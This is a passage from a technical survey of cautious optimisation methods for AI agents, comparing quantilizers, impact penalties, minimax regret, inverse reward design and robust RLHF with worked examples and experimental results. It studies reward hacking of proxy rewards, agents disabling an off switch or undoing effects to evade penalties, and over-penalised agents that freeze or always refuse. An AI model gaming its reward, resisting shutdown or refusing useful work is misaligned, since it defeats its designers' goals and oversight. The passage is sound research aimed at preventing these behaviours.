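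*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates exactly how best-of-n affects true reward in a small artificial problem, for every n up to 4,096. The base distribution has a true reward of about 0.31. When the proxy overrates outputs that are rare in the base distribution, the true reward rises to about 0.68 as n grows and then falls towards 0.10. When the largest error is on an output that is already common, the true reward falls from the start as selection grows stronger. In that case, even a method with tight limits on its adjustments to the base ended up with a true reward of about 0.04 and a proxy reward of 0.87. The 1/q guarantee would lead us to expect this, because it limits expected harm only to 1/q times that of the base distribution, which offers little protection when the base is already harmful.

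*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block et al., 2025) proves bounds on how far best-of-n falls short of a better policy. One part of the bound shrinks as n grows, because a good answer is more likely to be among the samples, while the other grows with the square root of n, because the samples include more answers that the reward model overrates. If n is well chosen, best-of-n can be close to the best possible method, provided that the ratio of an answer's probability under the better policy to its probability under the base model is never too large. A quantilizer limits the same ratio for its own policy to 1/q.

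Huang and colleagues also propose a method that does not deteriorate as n grows. It discards answers below a cut-off and makes each of the others more likely in proportion to how far its score exceeds the cut-off, whereas a quantilizer treats everything above the cut-off alike. The methods differ because Huang and colleagues use a hypothesis set that limits the reward model's average squared error, which penalises concentrated errors more heavily. An error of 5,000 on a one-in-a-million answer adds only 0.005 to the average error, but 25 to the average squared error. Since the limit stops the adversary from choosing such an error, the agent can safely favour the top answers more. The method still follows maximin, although it comes with regret bounds. On grade-school maths problems, the accuracy of best-of-n first rose and then fell as n increased, while the new method's accuracy did not fall.

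Another approach keeps best-of-n and tunes n. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the point beyond which more selection stops improving the true reward the "hacking threshold", and develops ways to stay near it. Huang and colleagues doubt that one can find this point in practice, especially for each prompt separately. Their own method avoids that problem, but it has a pessimism setting whose ideal value depends on the reward model's unknown error.

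### Is the loss of performance too large?

In Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) do not expect quantilizers to be an efficient safety measure, because weaker optimisation restricts all of an agent's planning, not only the harmful part.

How much performance a quantilizer gives up depends on the base distribution. In the example, the 0.1-quantilizer gives up little, with an average proxy reward of 0.95 out of a possible 1. But if only one in a million of the base distribution's attempts would solve a hard research problem, a 0.1-quantilizer would solve it at most once in 100,000 attempts. To succeed reliably, it would need a q of about one in a million, and the guarantee would then allow a million times the base level of harm. The DeepMind judgement is therefore convincing for tasks far beyond what the base distribution can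 do. It is less convincing when the base is already a capable model that often gives a good answer, which is when best-of-n sampling is popular.

Shah and colleagues discuss minimax regret separately, as a way to limit an agent's certainty instead of its optimisation. They think its purest forms would also sacrifice a lot of performance, but they are more hopeful that researchers can improve on them. They add that most of these methods are untested in frontier AI systems. The two approaches overlap, because minimax regret recommends a quantilizer when there are many actions and the hidden cost is purely harmful.

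## What kind of caution does an impact penalty express?

An impact penalty keeps an agent close to what would have happened if it had done nothing, rather than to what people usually do, as a quantilizer does. The designer subtracts from the task reward a measure of how much the agent changes the world, hoping to prevent damage that nobody thought to forbid. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares a robot that breaks a vase to cross a room faster with one that breaks eggs to make an omelette. A ban on irreversible actions would rule out both, but a penalty of the right size outweighs the time saved by breaking the vase without outweighing the reward for the omelette.

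Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a penalty called attainable utility preservation (AUP). The designer supplies n auxiliary reward functions, which represent other goals the agent might have had. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward the agent could still collect for auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s, and write ∅ for the null action. In the averaged form used by Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, the agent's reward is

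R(s, a) − (λ/n) Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

where R is the task reward and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The agent does not pursue the auxiliary goals, but it loses reward for changing how well it could pursue them. The idea is that breaking expensive equipment gets in the way of many goals, probably including the one the designers really have in mind.

Relative reachability, the penalty that Krakovna and colleagues proposed, counts only losses in the agent's ability to reach states. For each possible state of the world, it compares how easily the agent can get there now with how easily the agent could have got there under a baseline such as inaction. The penalty is the average reduction over all states, with any increase counted as zero.

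Turner and colleagues penalise gains in an agent's abilities as well as losses, because a penalty on losses alone would not discourage the agent from disabling its off switch. If doing nothing would lead to shutdown, an agent that disables the switch can do more than it could have after inaction. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising every difference can also hinder desirable changes.

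### How the penalties relate to regret

Suppose the true goal might be any of the auxiliary goals. If it is goal i, then Qᵢ(s, ∅) − Qᵢ(s, a) is the baseline regret of action a, with the null action as the reference. AUP averages the absolute value of this quantity over the goals. Relative reachability does much the same with one goal for each state, but sets negative values to zero instead of taking absolute values. Unlike minimax regret, neither penalty uses the worst case over goals or compares an action with the best alternative.

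If a designer kept the signs of the differences, the average would rank actions by expected value with equal probabilities, because subtracting the null action's average from every action's average does not change their order. AUP differs from expected value because it does not let a gain for one goal offset a loss for another.

Turner and colleagues describe their aim in terms of regret. They imagine designers who correct the reward function over several rounds and want low regret over the whole process, measured by the correct reward function. They avoid worst-case optimisation because they do not assume anyone can write down a reasonable set of candidate reward functions. The auxiliary goals need not include the true goal, but their evidence that AUP still protects it comes from experiments, not a proof.

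A designer who wants a worst-case rule can replace the average loss with the largest one. Suppose the designer wants the task done first and goal i pursued afterwards, and values the two equally. With λ = 1, the agent minimises its largest baseline regret, provided that no single action is better than inaction for every goal at once.

### Three goals and three actions

Suppose a robot has to carry a box across a room, and a vase stands in the direct path. Afterwards the designer will want the robot to arrange flowers in the vase, sweep the floor or sort books. Going around the vase uses a little battery power, which lowers what the robot can achieve for each of these later goals by 1.

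| Action | Task reward | Flowers | Sweeping | Books | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null action | 0 | 20 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Detour | 4 | 19 | 4 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Direct path | 8 | 8 | 5 | 10 | 4 | 12 |

With the average penalty, the detour scores 4 − λ and the direct path 8 − 4λ. The robot takes the direct path and breaks the vase if λ is below 4/3, takes the detour if λ is between 4/3 and 4, and does nothing if λ is above 4. With the maximum penalty, the direct path scores 8 − 12λ, so the robot switches to the detour at about λ = 0.36 but still stops acting at λ = 4.

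Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, prove a general version of this threshold. They divide each action's extra reward over the null action by its penalty, and show that the agent never acts once λ reaches the largest of these ratios across all states. The ratios here are 4 for the detour and 2 for the direct path, so the robot stops when λ reaches 4, the ratio for the mildest useful action. The result requires every action except the null action to have some penalty. If the detour had none, no value of λ would stop the robot from taking it.

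To apply maximin value and minimax regret, add the task reward to what the robot could still achieve for each goal.

| Value | Flowers | Sweeping | Books | Lowest value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null action | 20 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| Detour | 23 | 8 | 13 | 8 | 5 |
| Direct path | 16 | 13 | 18 | 13 | 7 |

Maximin value selects the direct path, as does the average penalty with λ = 1. Minimax regret and the maximum penalty select the detour. Under maximin, the robot breaks the vase because the flowers goal starts with such a high value that it is not the worst case even after losing 12. If the null action were worth 20 under all three goals, maximin would select the detour too. If the robot can randomise, minimax regret protects the vase less, because the robot would take the direct path with probability 5/12, while under the maximum penalty it would still never break the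 vase.

Penalising gains as well as losses can rule out the sensible option. Suppose the detour passes a charging station, so that it raises each attainable value by 3 instead of lowering it by 1. AUP penalises this increase, so the detour scores 4 − 3λ. This is below the direct path's score until λ reaches 4, and by then both scores are negative. The robot therefore breaks the vase if λ is below 2 and does nothing if λ is above 2. If AUP counted only losses, the robot would take the detour for every λ above 1.

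### What should λ be?

Turner derives a similar penalty from a game in which the agent does not know the true goal but assigns probabilities to the possible goals. At each step, the designer reveals the goal with probability p. Until then, the best policy maximises the expected reward minus p/(1 − p) times the expected loss of attainable value relative to inaction. In this game, λ is the odds of being told the goal at the next step. If p is 0.2, λ is 0.25.

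Turner concludes that the later an agent expects to be corrected, the more conservative it should be, but the formula implies the reverse. As p falls towards zero, so does λ, because an agent that nobody will correct has no reason to keep other goals attainable.

The derivation supports only the part of AUP that keeps options open. In the derivation, gains count in the agent's favour, and the inaction term does not affect the choice because the agent cannot influence it. Turner acknowledges that no existing penalty is the solution to the game.

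### Compared with what?

The general argument for a fixed comparator does not determine which comparator to use, and each obvious choice has led to bad behaviour in a small test world.

| Baseline | The state used for comparison | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world before the agent did anything | The agent takes sushi off a conveyor belt so that a person cannot eat it |
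| Inaction from the start | The world if the agent had never acted | The agent rescues a vase, collects its reward and puts the vase back to break |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | The agent leaves a door open, and the wind breaks a vase |

The sushi agent interferes because eating is irreversible, and the starting-state baseline penalises irreversible changes even when someone else causes them. Comparing with inaction instead solves this problem but can lead to another, called offsetting. Suppose an agent is rewarded for saving a vase that would otherwise have fallen off the end of a conveyor belt. The intact vase then counts as a deviation from inaction at every later step, and the agent can end the penalty by letting the vase break after it has been rewarded.

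Stepwise inaction avoids offsetting by penalising each action only once, but it can miss delayed effects. An agent that drops a vase from a tall building gets no penalty when the vase breaks, because by then it would break even if the agent did nothing. The usual remedy is to simulate what would follow from each action if the agent then did nothing. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of an open door to show that this remedy is incomplete. The agent has to open the door to go to the shop, and it is penalised then for the breakage that leaving the door open would cause. Closing the door afterwards doesn't reduce that penalty, so the agent has no reason to close it.

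They recommend comparing with inaction from the start, which would make the agent close the door. But the same baseline made the other agent put the vase back on the belt. Undoing an earlier effect is right only in the door case, and a comparison with inaction cannot distinguish the two cases without information about which effects the designers wanted.

Inaction can also be harmful. On a winding road, a car whose driver does nothing will crash, so an agent driving it gets no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats, since the crash would spill it anyway. If λ is large, the agent prefers crashing to steering. Krakovna and colleagues reply that the baseline represents what happens by default, and that the agent does not cause bad default outcomes. That is a reasonable way to assign responsibility, but it doesn't prevent the crash. Following the road would be a better baseline for a car, but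 such a default is hard to define without knowing the task.

### From gridworlds to text games

The early experiments used gridworlds, which are tiny simulated worlds made of squares. In a later version of their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines and three ways of measuring change, including AUP's. Relative reachability and AUP did best with the stepwise inaction baseline. Agents trained this way avoided the sushi and vase failures and didn't push a box into a corner. Agents with a simpler penalty for being unable to return to the baseline state did push the box into the corner, because that penalty was at its maximum for every irreversible move. The researchers chose each penalty's weight by checking which value performed best on the designers' true objective, which isn't possible for a designer who doesn't know that objective.

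In 2019, Turner and colleagues tested AUP with 30 random auxiliary goals in five gridworlds. The version that looked nine steps ahead behaved well in all five, while relative reachability did so in three and an ordinary learner in two. Relative reachability interfered with the off switch in one gridworld and put the rescued vase back on the belt in another. Turner and colleagues attribute these failures to its baseline and to the fact that it counts only losses. They expect that it would pass all five tests with AUP's design choices.

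These tests also showed how a penalty can cause paralysis. The 2019 version of AUP divides the total change in attainable values by the total the agent could attain after doing nothing. In most of the worlds, reaching the goal gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode, which reduced every attainable value to zero. Finishing the task was therefore worth 1 − λ, and the agent never finished when λ was above 1.

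Turner later tested more directly whether AUP protects goals the agent has never seen. After ten steps, the agent had to switch to a new random goal. In a world with a movable crate, AUP did better than an ordinary agent for 780 of 1,000 goals, but in a world with a pacing human, it did better for only 493, which is no better than chance.

AUP also worked in SafeLife, a much larger game based on Conway's Game of Life, where agents can disturb fragile patterns of living cells. On a task with randomly appearing cells, AUP earned 111% of the ordinary agent's reward with 39% of its side effects. On a task with many fragile patterns, AUP had 63% of the ordinary agent's side effects but earned less reward. When λ was high enough, the agent stopped moving. Training and testing used the same levels, so these results give little evidence about unfamiliar levels.

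*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) described impact measures as still limited to simple settings such as gridworlds, because they require the agent to observe the state of its environment. Overman and Bayati avoid this requirement by replacing the attainable values with scores from other models, called overseers. The penalty adds up how far each overseer's score for an action differs from its score for a cautious baseline action. They also adjust λ during use, raising it after a harmful action and lowering it slightly after a harmless one, so that the long-run rate of harm settles at or below a target the designer chooses.

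They tested the method on two text adventure games in which players can lie, steal or hurt people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the available actions by expected reward, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers. With a target of 10%, violations fell from 21.5% to 10.9% of steps in one game, while the average reward fell from 54 to 49. In the other, violations fell from 30% to 8.2% and the average reward from 435 to 332. The games have no null action, so the baseline was the action with the fewest violations, as counted by separate calls to Sonnet. Choosing a baseline this way requires the designer to already know a good deal about what is harmful.

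One experiment compared this method with AUP at a fixed λ of 0.2 in a gridworld where the risk of harming wildlife rises and falls with the seasons. In the quiet season, the fixed agent waited up to 33 steps in a row and visited 19 squares in a 70-step run, while the adjusting agent visited 36. The adjusting agent did more harm that season, 55 units compared with 19. In the busy season, the fixed agent waited longer and did more harm, 88 units compared with 61.

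The guarantee holds for any sequence of situations, even one an adversary chose, as long as the baseline action is harmless. But it limits only how often harm occurs, not how severe a single case can be, and λ rises only after harm happens. Overman and Bayati say the method is less suited to very rare catastrophes.

### Which goals should the agent preserve?

In one of the 2019 gridworlds, five random auxiliary goals were enough to prevent the side effect. In SafeLife, one auxiliary goal worked well, but four or eight did worse, and the researchers could not explain why.

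An average can also dilute an important loss. Suppose the designer of the box-carrying robot adds 97 goals that don't involve the vase, each affected in the same way as the sweeping and book goals. The average loss from breaking the vase falls from 4 to 0.12, while the average loss from the detour stays at 1. The robot then breaks the vase for any λ up to about 67 and does nothing at higher values. The added goals don't change the maximum penalty.

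The maximum penalty is instead vulnerable to a single badly chosen goal. Suppose one auxiliary goal is to leave the box where it is, and carrying the box away loses all 20 of that goal's points. The largest loss is then 20 for both the detour and the direct path, so the robot takes the direct path when λ is below 0.4 and does nothing otherwise. With random goals, some will almost always conflict with the task in this way, so the average is the more practical choice despite the dilution.

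Both versions also do not penalize harm that does not affect what the agent can do later. If getting around the agency's fee leaves the agent exactly as capable as before, the penalty for doing so is zero, however much the agency minds. Turner mentions a similar limitation for effects far away from the agent.

### Asking which side effects are acceptable

An agent can also ask a person before it changes something. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes a robot that divides the features of its surroundings into those it may change, those it must not change and those it is unsure about. It leaves the uncertain features alone until a person gives permission. This is worst-case reasoning, since any unapproved change might be unacceptable. But the robot can ask about only a limited number of features, so it uses minimax regret to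 choose which ones.

Suppose a robot can take one of three routes. The first is safe and worth −10, the second dirties a carpet and is worth −2, and the third moves a box and is worth −4. The robot may ask about either the carpet or the box, but not both.

- If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that only the box is movable. The robot takes the safe route when it could have had −4, for a regret of 6.
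- If it asks about the box, the worst case is that only the carpet may get dirty. It could have had −2, so its regret is 8.

The robot therefore asks about the carpet. Regret here is measured against asking the other question, not against knowing everything. Maximin value ranks the two questions equally, because the person might refuse permission whichever one the robot asks, leaving it with −10.

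Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 1,500 random layouts of a 6 × 6 grid with ten carpets. It found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, in less time. A simpler heuristic did nearly as well when the robot could ask about only a few carpets. The gap was largest when the robot could ask about four and all ten were relevant.

A poor question can waste the person's time but cannot make the robot unsafe, since the robot still changes only what it has permission to change. Minimax regret is therefore much less risky here than when the robot uses it to choose actions directly. However, the robot needs a complete model of its surroundings and a list of the features that might matter, and the number of plans it must compute can double with each relevant feature. The 2018 method also needs an existing safe plan to improve on. For robots without one, Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in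 *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, developed a method for finding a safe plan, or proving that none exists, with as few questions as possible.

Agents built on language models rarely come with such a list, and they may not ask even when a request is unclear. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes several versions of an agent trained on examples of what not to do. None of the versions learned to ask which contact the user meant when the task was ambiguous.

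## Which rule works better when the agent is unsure of its reward?

A robot that asks before it dirties a carpet already knows the reward for its task. If the reward itself is uncertain, any action in any state could have an unknown value, and the agent has to plan with what its users have told it so far. Regan and Boutilier define the hypothesis set by a lower and an upper limit on the reward for each action in each state.

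Finding the maximin policy for such a set is fairly easy. Minimax regret is harder because the adversary picks a rival policy as well as a reward function. Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, note that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. The agent also can't plan one step at a time, since the adversary could then switch to a different reward function at each step. Regan and Boutilier's program finds the best policy against a short list of reward functions, looks for another reward function that gives this policy a larger regret, adds it to the list and repeats. It stops when no such function exists.

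### Choosing what to ask the user

The agent can shrink the hypothesis set by asking a person whether the reward for an action in a given state is at least b, where b is halfway between the current limits on that reward. People find a yes-or-no question easier than giving an exact number. Regan and Boutilier compare two ways of choosing the action and state to ask about. One picks the pair with the widest gap between its reward limits. The other multiplies each gap by how often the agent's own policy, or the rival policy that could beat it by the most, takes that action in that state, and picks the pair with the largest product.

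In the fee-guarded database example, suppose the agent knows that the null action is worth 0 and that acting is worth between −100 and 10. The minimax-regret policy acts with probability 1/11, so the second method leads the agent to ask about acting. It first asks whether acting is worth at least −45. If the true value is −100, the answer is "no", and the agent learns that the null action is better. If the true value is 10, the agent learns that acting is better after four "yes" answers. An agent using maximin can also weight the widths by its policy, but that policy never acts, so no question gets a positive weight.

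Regan and Boutilier tested both rules on 20 random decision problems with 50 unknown rewards each. With minimax regret and the second method, the agent found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average. Its questions left 68% of the original uncertainty, measured by the total width of the limits on the rewards, because most of the rewards did not affect the choice of policy. Asking about the widest limits left only 16% but reduced regret more slowly.

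After the first few questions, the minimax regret agent also had a higher worst-case value than the maximin agents, even though maximin maximises worst-case value. Its questions had removed more of the relevant uncertainty. In a larger problem about sharing computing resources between two servers, the minimax regret agent's questions covered 12% of the 900 rewards, while those of the maximin agent that weighted its questions covered 68%.

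These results are good evidence for using minimax regret to choose questions, but the simulated users always answered correctly, so the true reward was never removed from the hypothesis set. One wrong answer from a real user could remove it permanently.

### Treating the stated reward as evidence

Designers usually write down a reward function instead of answering dozens of questions. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats this stated reward as evidence about the true one. In the paper's example, Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests her reward function in a world without lava, so it gives lava no sensible value. A robot that follows it literally may later drive into lava.

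Their method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well where they test them. The probability that Alice writes a particular reward function is proportional to

exp(β × true reward that the resulting behaviour earns in the test world),

where β measures how good she is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward function. One that penalises lava and one that ignores it would lead to the same behaviour in Alice's tests, so her stated reward is no evidence for either over the other. The robot draws a sample of reward functions from these probabilities and plans for the worst one in the sample, which is maximin value.

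In small gridworlds where 5% of the squares were lava, this robot entered lava much less often than one that followed the stated reward literally. It did so even when it had no lava detector and received only a list of 50 numbers for each square. Both robots did worse when the stated reward relied on a terrain classifier, which could misclassify lava as the target.

### Where is zero?

Planning for the worst reward function requires a common zero point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that without one, the robot's choice can depend on an arbitrary encoding. If a designer encodes the options so that one action has a reward of exactly 0 under every hypothesis, the robot will take that action unless another beats it under every hypothesis. This encoding turns maximin value into baseline regret, with that action as the reference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare three ways of choosing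 the reference deliberately.

| Reference that counts as zero | What the robot does when very unsure | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|
| The starting state | Stays where it is | Baseline regret against inaction |
| Average behaviour in the test world | Behaves as it did in Alice's tests | Baseline regret against past behaviour |
| A weighted total over all possible paths | Takes a path that compares well with the others under each reward function | A softened minimax regret |

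The last option is close to minimax regret because the total is the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, which depends mostly on the best paths. The second option worked best in a preliminary comparison. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest this was because the new worlds closely resembled the old ones, and expect the best reference to depend on the situation. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) also lists comparison with reference features as one of several ways to plan cautiously.

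Suppose a dirt route is worth −5, and a shortcut is worth −2 plus the value of some unfamiliar terrain, which could be anywhere from −20 to 20. A robot using maximin with the dirt route as its reference takes the dirt route. A robot using minimax regret to choose between the routes takes the shortcut, because its largest possible regret is 17, compared with 23 for the dirt route. Alice's tests contain no information about the terrain, so it could as easily be very good as very bad. Minimax regret treats these two possibilities equally, which makes it the more reckless rule for hazards that nobody foresaw.

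The caution that keeps the robot safe also makes it avoid good surprises, such as what Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "a giant pot of gold". They expect follow-up questions to the designer to be essential. Here, asking whether the terrain is worth at least 0 would remove most of the regret. If it is, the shortcut is certainly better, and if it is not, the dirt route's regret is at most 3.

In the comparison, worst-case planning also worked much better when the adversary chose a new reward function at every step than when it chose one for the whole path, probably because the planner considers only a sample of reward functions. To make the robot avoid several kinds of dangerous terrain, the whole-path version needs one sampled reward function that penalises them all, and a small sample may not contain one. The robot's caution then depends partly on how many samples it draws.

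### Guarding against the worst few per cent

Once an agent has probabilities for the reward functions, it does not have to plan for the single worst one. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, propose a method called BROIL for agents that infer their reward from demonstrations. It maximises

λ × (average score) + (1 − λ) × (average score over the worst 1 − α of the hypotheses).

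The second average is the conditional value at risk (CVaR). With α = 0.95, it covers the worst 5% of the probability distribution. The designer sets λ between 0, for the most cautious agent, and 1, for one that maximises expected value. The score can be either the policy's value or that value minus the demonstrator's. This difference is baseline regret with the sign reversed.

These two scores can lead to different choices. Suppose a robot can take a long path over five white squares or a shortcut over one white square and one red one. The demonstrator, who started elsewhere, crossed four white squares and no red ones. The robot is unsure how much crossing each colour lowers its reward.

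| Path | White costs 1, red costs 8 | White costs 4, red costs 9 | Lowest value | Largest baseline regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long path | −5 | −20 | −20 | 4 |
| Shortcut | −9 | −13 | −13 | 5 |
| Demonstrator's path | −4 | −16 | | |

The value score is higher for the shortcut because, in the worst case, every step carries a large penalty. The baseline score is higher for the long path because the demonstrator would also have incurred any large penalties on white squares, so they count less against the robot. Ordinary minimax regret would choose the shortcut, whose largest regret is 4, compared with 7 for the long path.

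Brown and colleagues found the same pattern in a small gridworld with one demonstration. At its most cautious, the value version crossed a red square, while the baseline version avoided red completely. If the demonstrator avoided red because it is dangerous, the baseline version is safer. But the baseline version depends on the demonstrator being a good reference, and one demonstration on a purpose-built grid is little evidence of which version works better in general.

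In another test, a factory could replace machine parts or let its machines age. Letting them age had a small average cost but a slight chance of a very large one. The expected-value policy never replaced parts. The most cautious policy always replaced them in the oldest machines and sometimes in the middle-aged ones. Policies with intermediate levels of caution slightly lowered the average value but greatly improved the worst 1% of cases. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method to continuous movements and to worlds whose dynamics the agent does not know.

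*Tractable Objectives for Robust Policy Optimization* (Chen and Bowling, 2012) introduces a related approach called k-of-N. It draws N hypotheses at random from the agent's beliefs and scores a policy by its average value over the k hypotheses in which it does worst. If k equals N, this is ordinary expected value. As N grows with k/N fixed, the score approaches the conditional value at risk (CVaR) over the worst k/N of the probability (*Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection*, 2023).

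In the database example, suppose world B has a probability of 5%. Acting has an expected value of 4.5, but under 1-of-5 it scores about −15, because there is a 23% chance that at least one of the five draws is B. The agent therefore does nothing. If evidence lowers the probability of B to 1%, the score rises to about 4.6 and the agent acts. But this caution depends on the agent having accurate probabilities, and with the jackpot in G, the agent would act even if B had a probability of 5%.

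### Two objectives for training a language model

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If training goes on too long, the answers can get worse while the scores keep rising, as with best-of-n sampling when n is too large.

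*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) makes the fullest direct comparison of the two rules in this setting. For a given prompt, let rᵢ be the proxy reward of answer i and πᵢ the probability that the language model gives that answer. The hypothesis set contains every list of average true rewards that differs from the proxy rewards by at most a budget δ in total.

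Under the value rule, the adversary uses the whole budget to lower the reward of the most common answer. The best policy therefore maximises

Σ πᵢrᵢ − δ × maxᵢ πᵢ.

Under the regret rule, the adversary does most damage by raising the reward of an answer that the model gives too rarely. If it adds δ to answer i, the best possible reward becomes rᵢ + δ, and the model earns Σ πᵢrᵢ + δπᵢ. The best policy minimises the largest difference between the two,

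δ + maxᵢ (rᵢ − δπᵢ) − Σ πᵢrᵢ.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, with proxy rewards 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2, and the budget is 0.5.

| Policy | Probabilities of the three answers | Average proxy reward | Lowest value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the proxy | 1 / 0 / 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Value rule | 0.5 / 0.5 / 0 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Regret rule | 0.7 / 0.3 / 0 | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.21 |

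The value rule divides the probability evenly because the adversary would target any answer that was more likely than the others. It would still do so if the second answer's proxy reward were 0.99 or 0.55. The regret rule would give the second answer a probability of 0.49 in the first case and 0.05 in the second, so it uses more of the information in the proxy. Wang and colleagues describe the general solution as water-filling. Each answer other than the best gets a probability proportional to how far its proxy reward exceeds a common level, and the best answer gets the rest. A larger budget lowers the level, so more answers receive some probability.

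They also prove that the regret rule earns at least as much true reward as the value rule whenever the proxy ranks all the answers correctly, even if its numbers are wrong. The proof shows that the regret rule always puts at least as much probability as the value rule on the top answer, on the top two together, and so on down the list. In the example, the regret rule puts 0.7 on the top answer and the value rule puts 0.5, while both put a total of 1 on the top two.

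The theorem shows that the regret rule loses less reward than the value rule when the proxy ranks the answers correctly. No caution is needed in that case, because following the proxy would do better than either rule. The theorem doesn't cover the case where training has found answers that the proxy wrongly ranks at the top, which is the usual reason for wanting protection. If the true rewards of the top two answers are swapped, which the budget allows, the value rule earns 0.90, the regret rule 0.86 and following the proxy 0.80.

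### What happened in training

A language model has too many possible answers to list, so Wang and colleagues approximate the regret rule during training. They sample a group of answers to each prompt and add a bonus to the proxy reward of the answers the adversary would favour. The simple version gives the bonus to one answer in the group. The refined version spreads it over several answers and raises the budget as the model moves away from its starting point, because the proxy is probably less reliable farther from that point.

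The experiment trained a language model with half a billion parameters and used a separate reward model as the judge. The proxy agreed with the judge on 85.7% of pairs of answers. The table gives each method's highest average gain over the starting model across five random seeds, as scored by the judge, and the proxy's estimate of the gain at that point. PPO and GRPO are standard training methods with no protection against errors in the proxy.

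| Method | Peak gain according to the judge | Gain according to the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 2.55 |
| Average of several reward models | 0.94 | 2.55 |
| Average minus a penalty for disagreement | 1.00 | 2.66 |
| Regret, simple version | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| Regret, refined version | 1.43 | 2.53 |

Worst-case value scored lower than no protection. Its score peaked at about the same distance from the starting model as the refined regret version's did, so the low score isn't just the result of the model changing less. Even the simple regret version scored 0.38 higher than worst-case value, which is good evidence that regret works better than value in this setting.

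The evidence that regret beats ordinary training is weaker, because the simple version did worse than both PPO and GRPO. The refined version's advantage therefore depends on how it spreads the bonus and adjusts the budget, and the same refinements might help other methods. Wang and colleagues also used a stronger reward model to calibrate the initial budget and tune other settings. A designer with such a model might prefer to train on it directly.

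The language model is also tiny by current standards, and the judge is a learned model that may share some of the proxy's mistakes. Comparing peak scores assumes that someone knows when to stop training. Most importantly, the experiment measures average quality, so it shows which rule loses less value in ordinary conversations. It includes no rare, catastrophic answers, so it can't show which rule would avoid them.

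### When the budget is very large

If a designer distrusts the proxy and chooses a very large budget, the regret rule makes every answer almost equally likely. In the example with three answers, a budget of 10 gives them probabilities of about 0.37, 0.35 and 0.29. The value rule also gives a uniform distribution once the budget exceeds 1.4. For a real language model, choosing uniformly from all possible answers would produce mostly gibberish and occasionally something harmful. With a quantilizer, a designer who distrusts the proxy can fall back on a base distribution of their choosing, which is a much better default.

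The two rules differ if the model can also refuse to answer and a refusal has a known value of 0.3. With a budget of 10, maximin value always refuses, because any other answer might be much worse. Minimax regret never refuses, because any other answer might be much better, like the jackpot in world G. Wang and colleagues' budget allows errors in both directions, so a designer who wants refusals would again have to limit the possible gains.

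### The case for pessimism about value

If the main worry is that the proxy overrates bad answers, it makes sense to lower the reward of any answer whose quality is uncertain. Developers often do this by training several reward models, called an ensemble, and combining their scores. They can take the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three are versions of one formula. An adversary may replace the distribution of scores with a worse one but pays a price, set by β, for moving away from the original. The resulting score for an answer is

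−β × log(average of exp(−r/β)),

where r runs over the scores of the reward models. A very large β gives the average and a very small one gives the lowest score. If the scores follow a bell curve, the formula reduces exactly to the average minus the variance divided by 2β.

Suppose eight of ten reward models score an answer 1 and the other two score it −1. The average is 0.6 and the lowest score is −1. The formula gives about 0.18 with β = 1 and about −0.68 with β = 0.2. With β = 0.2, the bell-curve version gives about −1.18, which is lower than any of the ten scores. Disagreement penalties can therefore be too pessimistic when a few reward models give very low scores and the rest give high ones.

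This is maximin value with a limited adversary, and it shows what each way of combining scores assumes. However, the argument is purely theoretical. For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues suggest setting β equal to the number that already controls how far the language model may move from its starting point, but they say the two need not be equal. The formula also cannot correct a mistake that all the reward models share. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, a disagreement penalty raised the peak gain only from 0.94 to 1.00, still below PPO's.

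Ensembles of reward models have a zero-point problem too, because comparisons between answers reveal only differences in reward. Suppose one model scores answers A and B at 1 and 0, and another scores them at 0 and 0.6. A has the higher minimum if the second model's scores all rise by 1, but B does if they all fall by 1. Both shifts fit the human comparisons equally well, so a maximin agent's choice would depend on a number that the data cannot determine.

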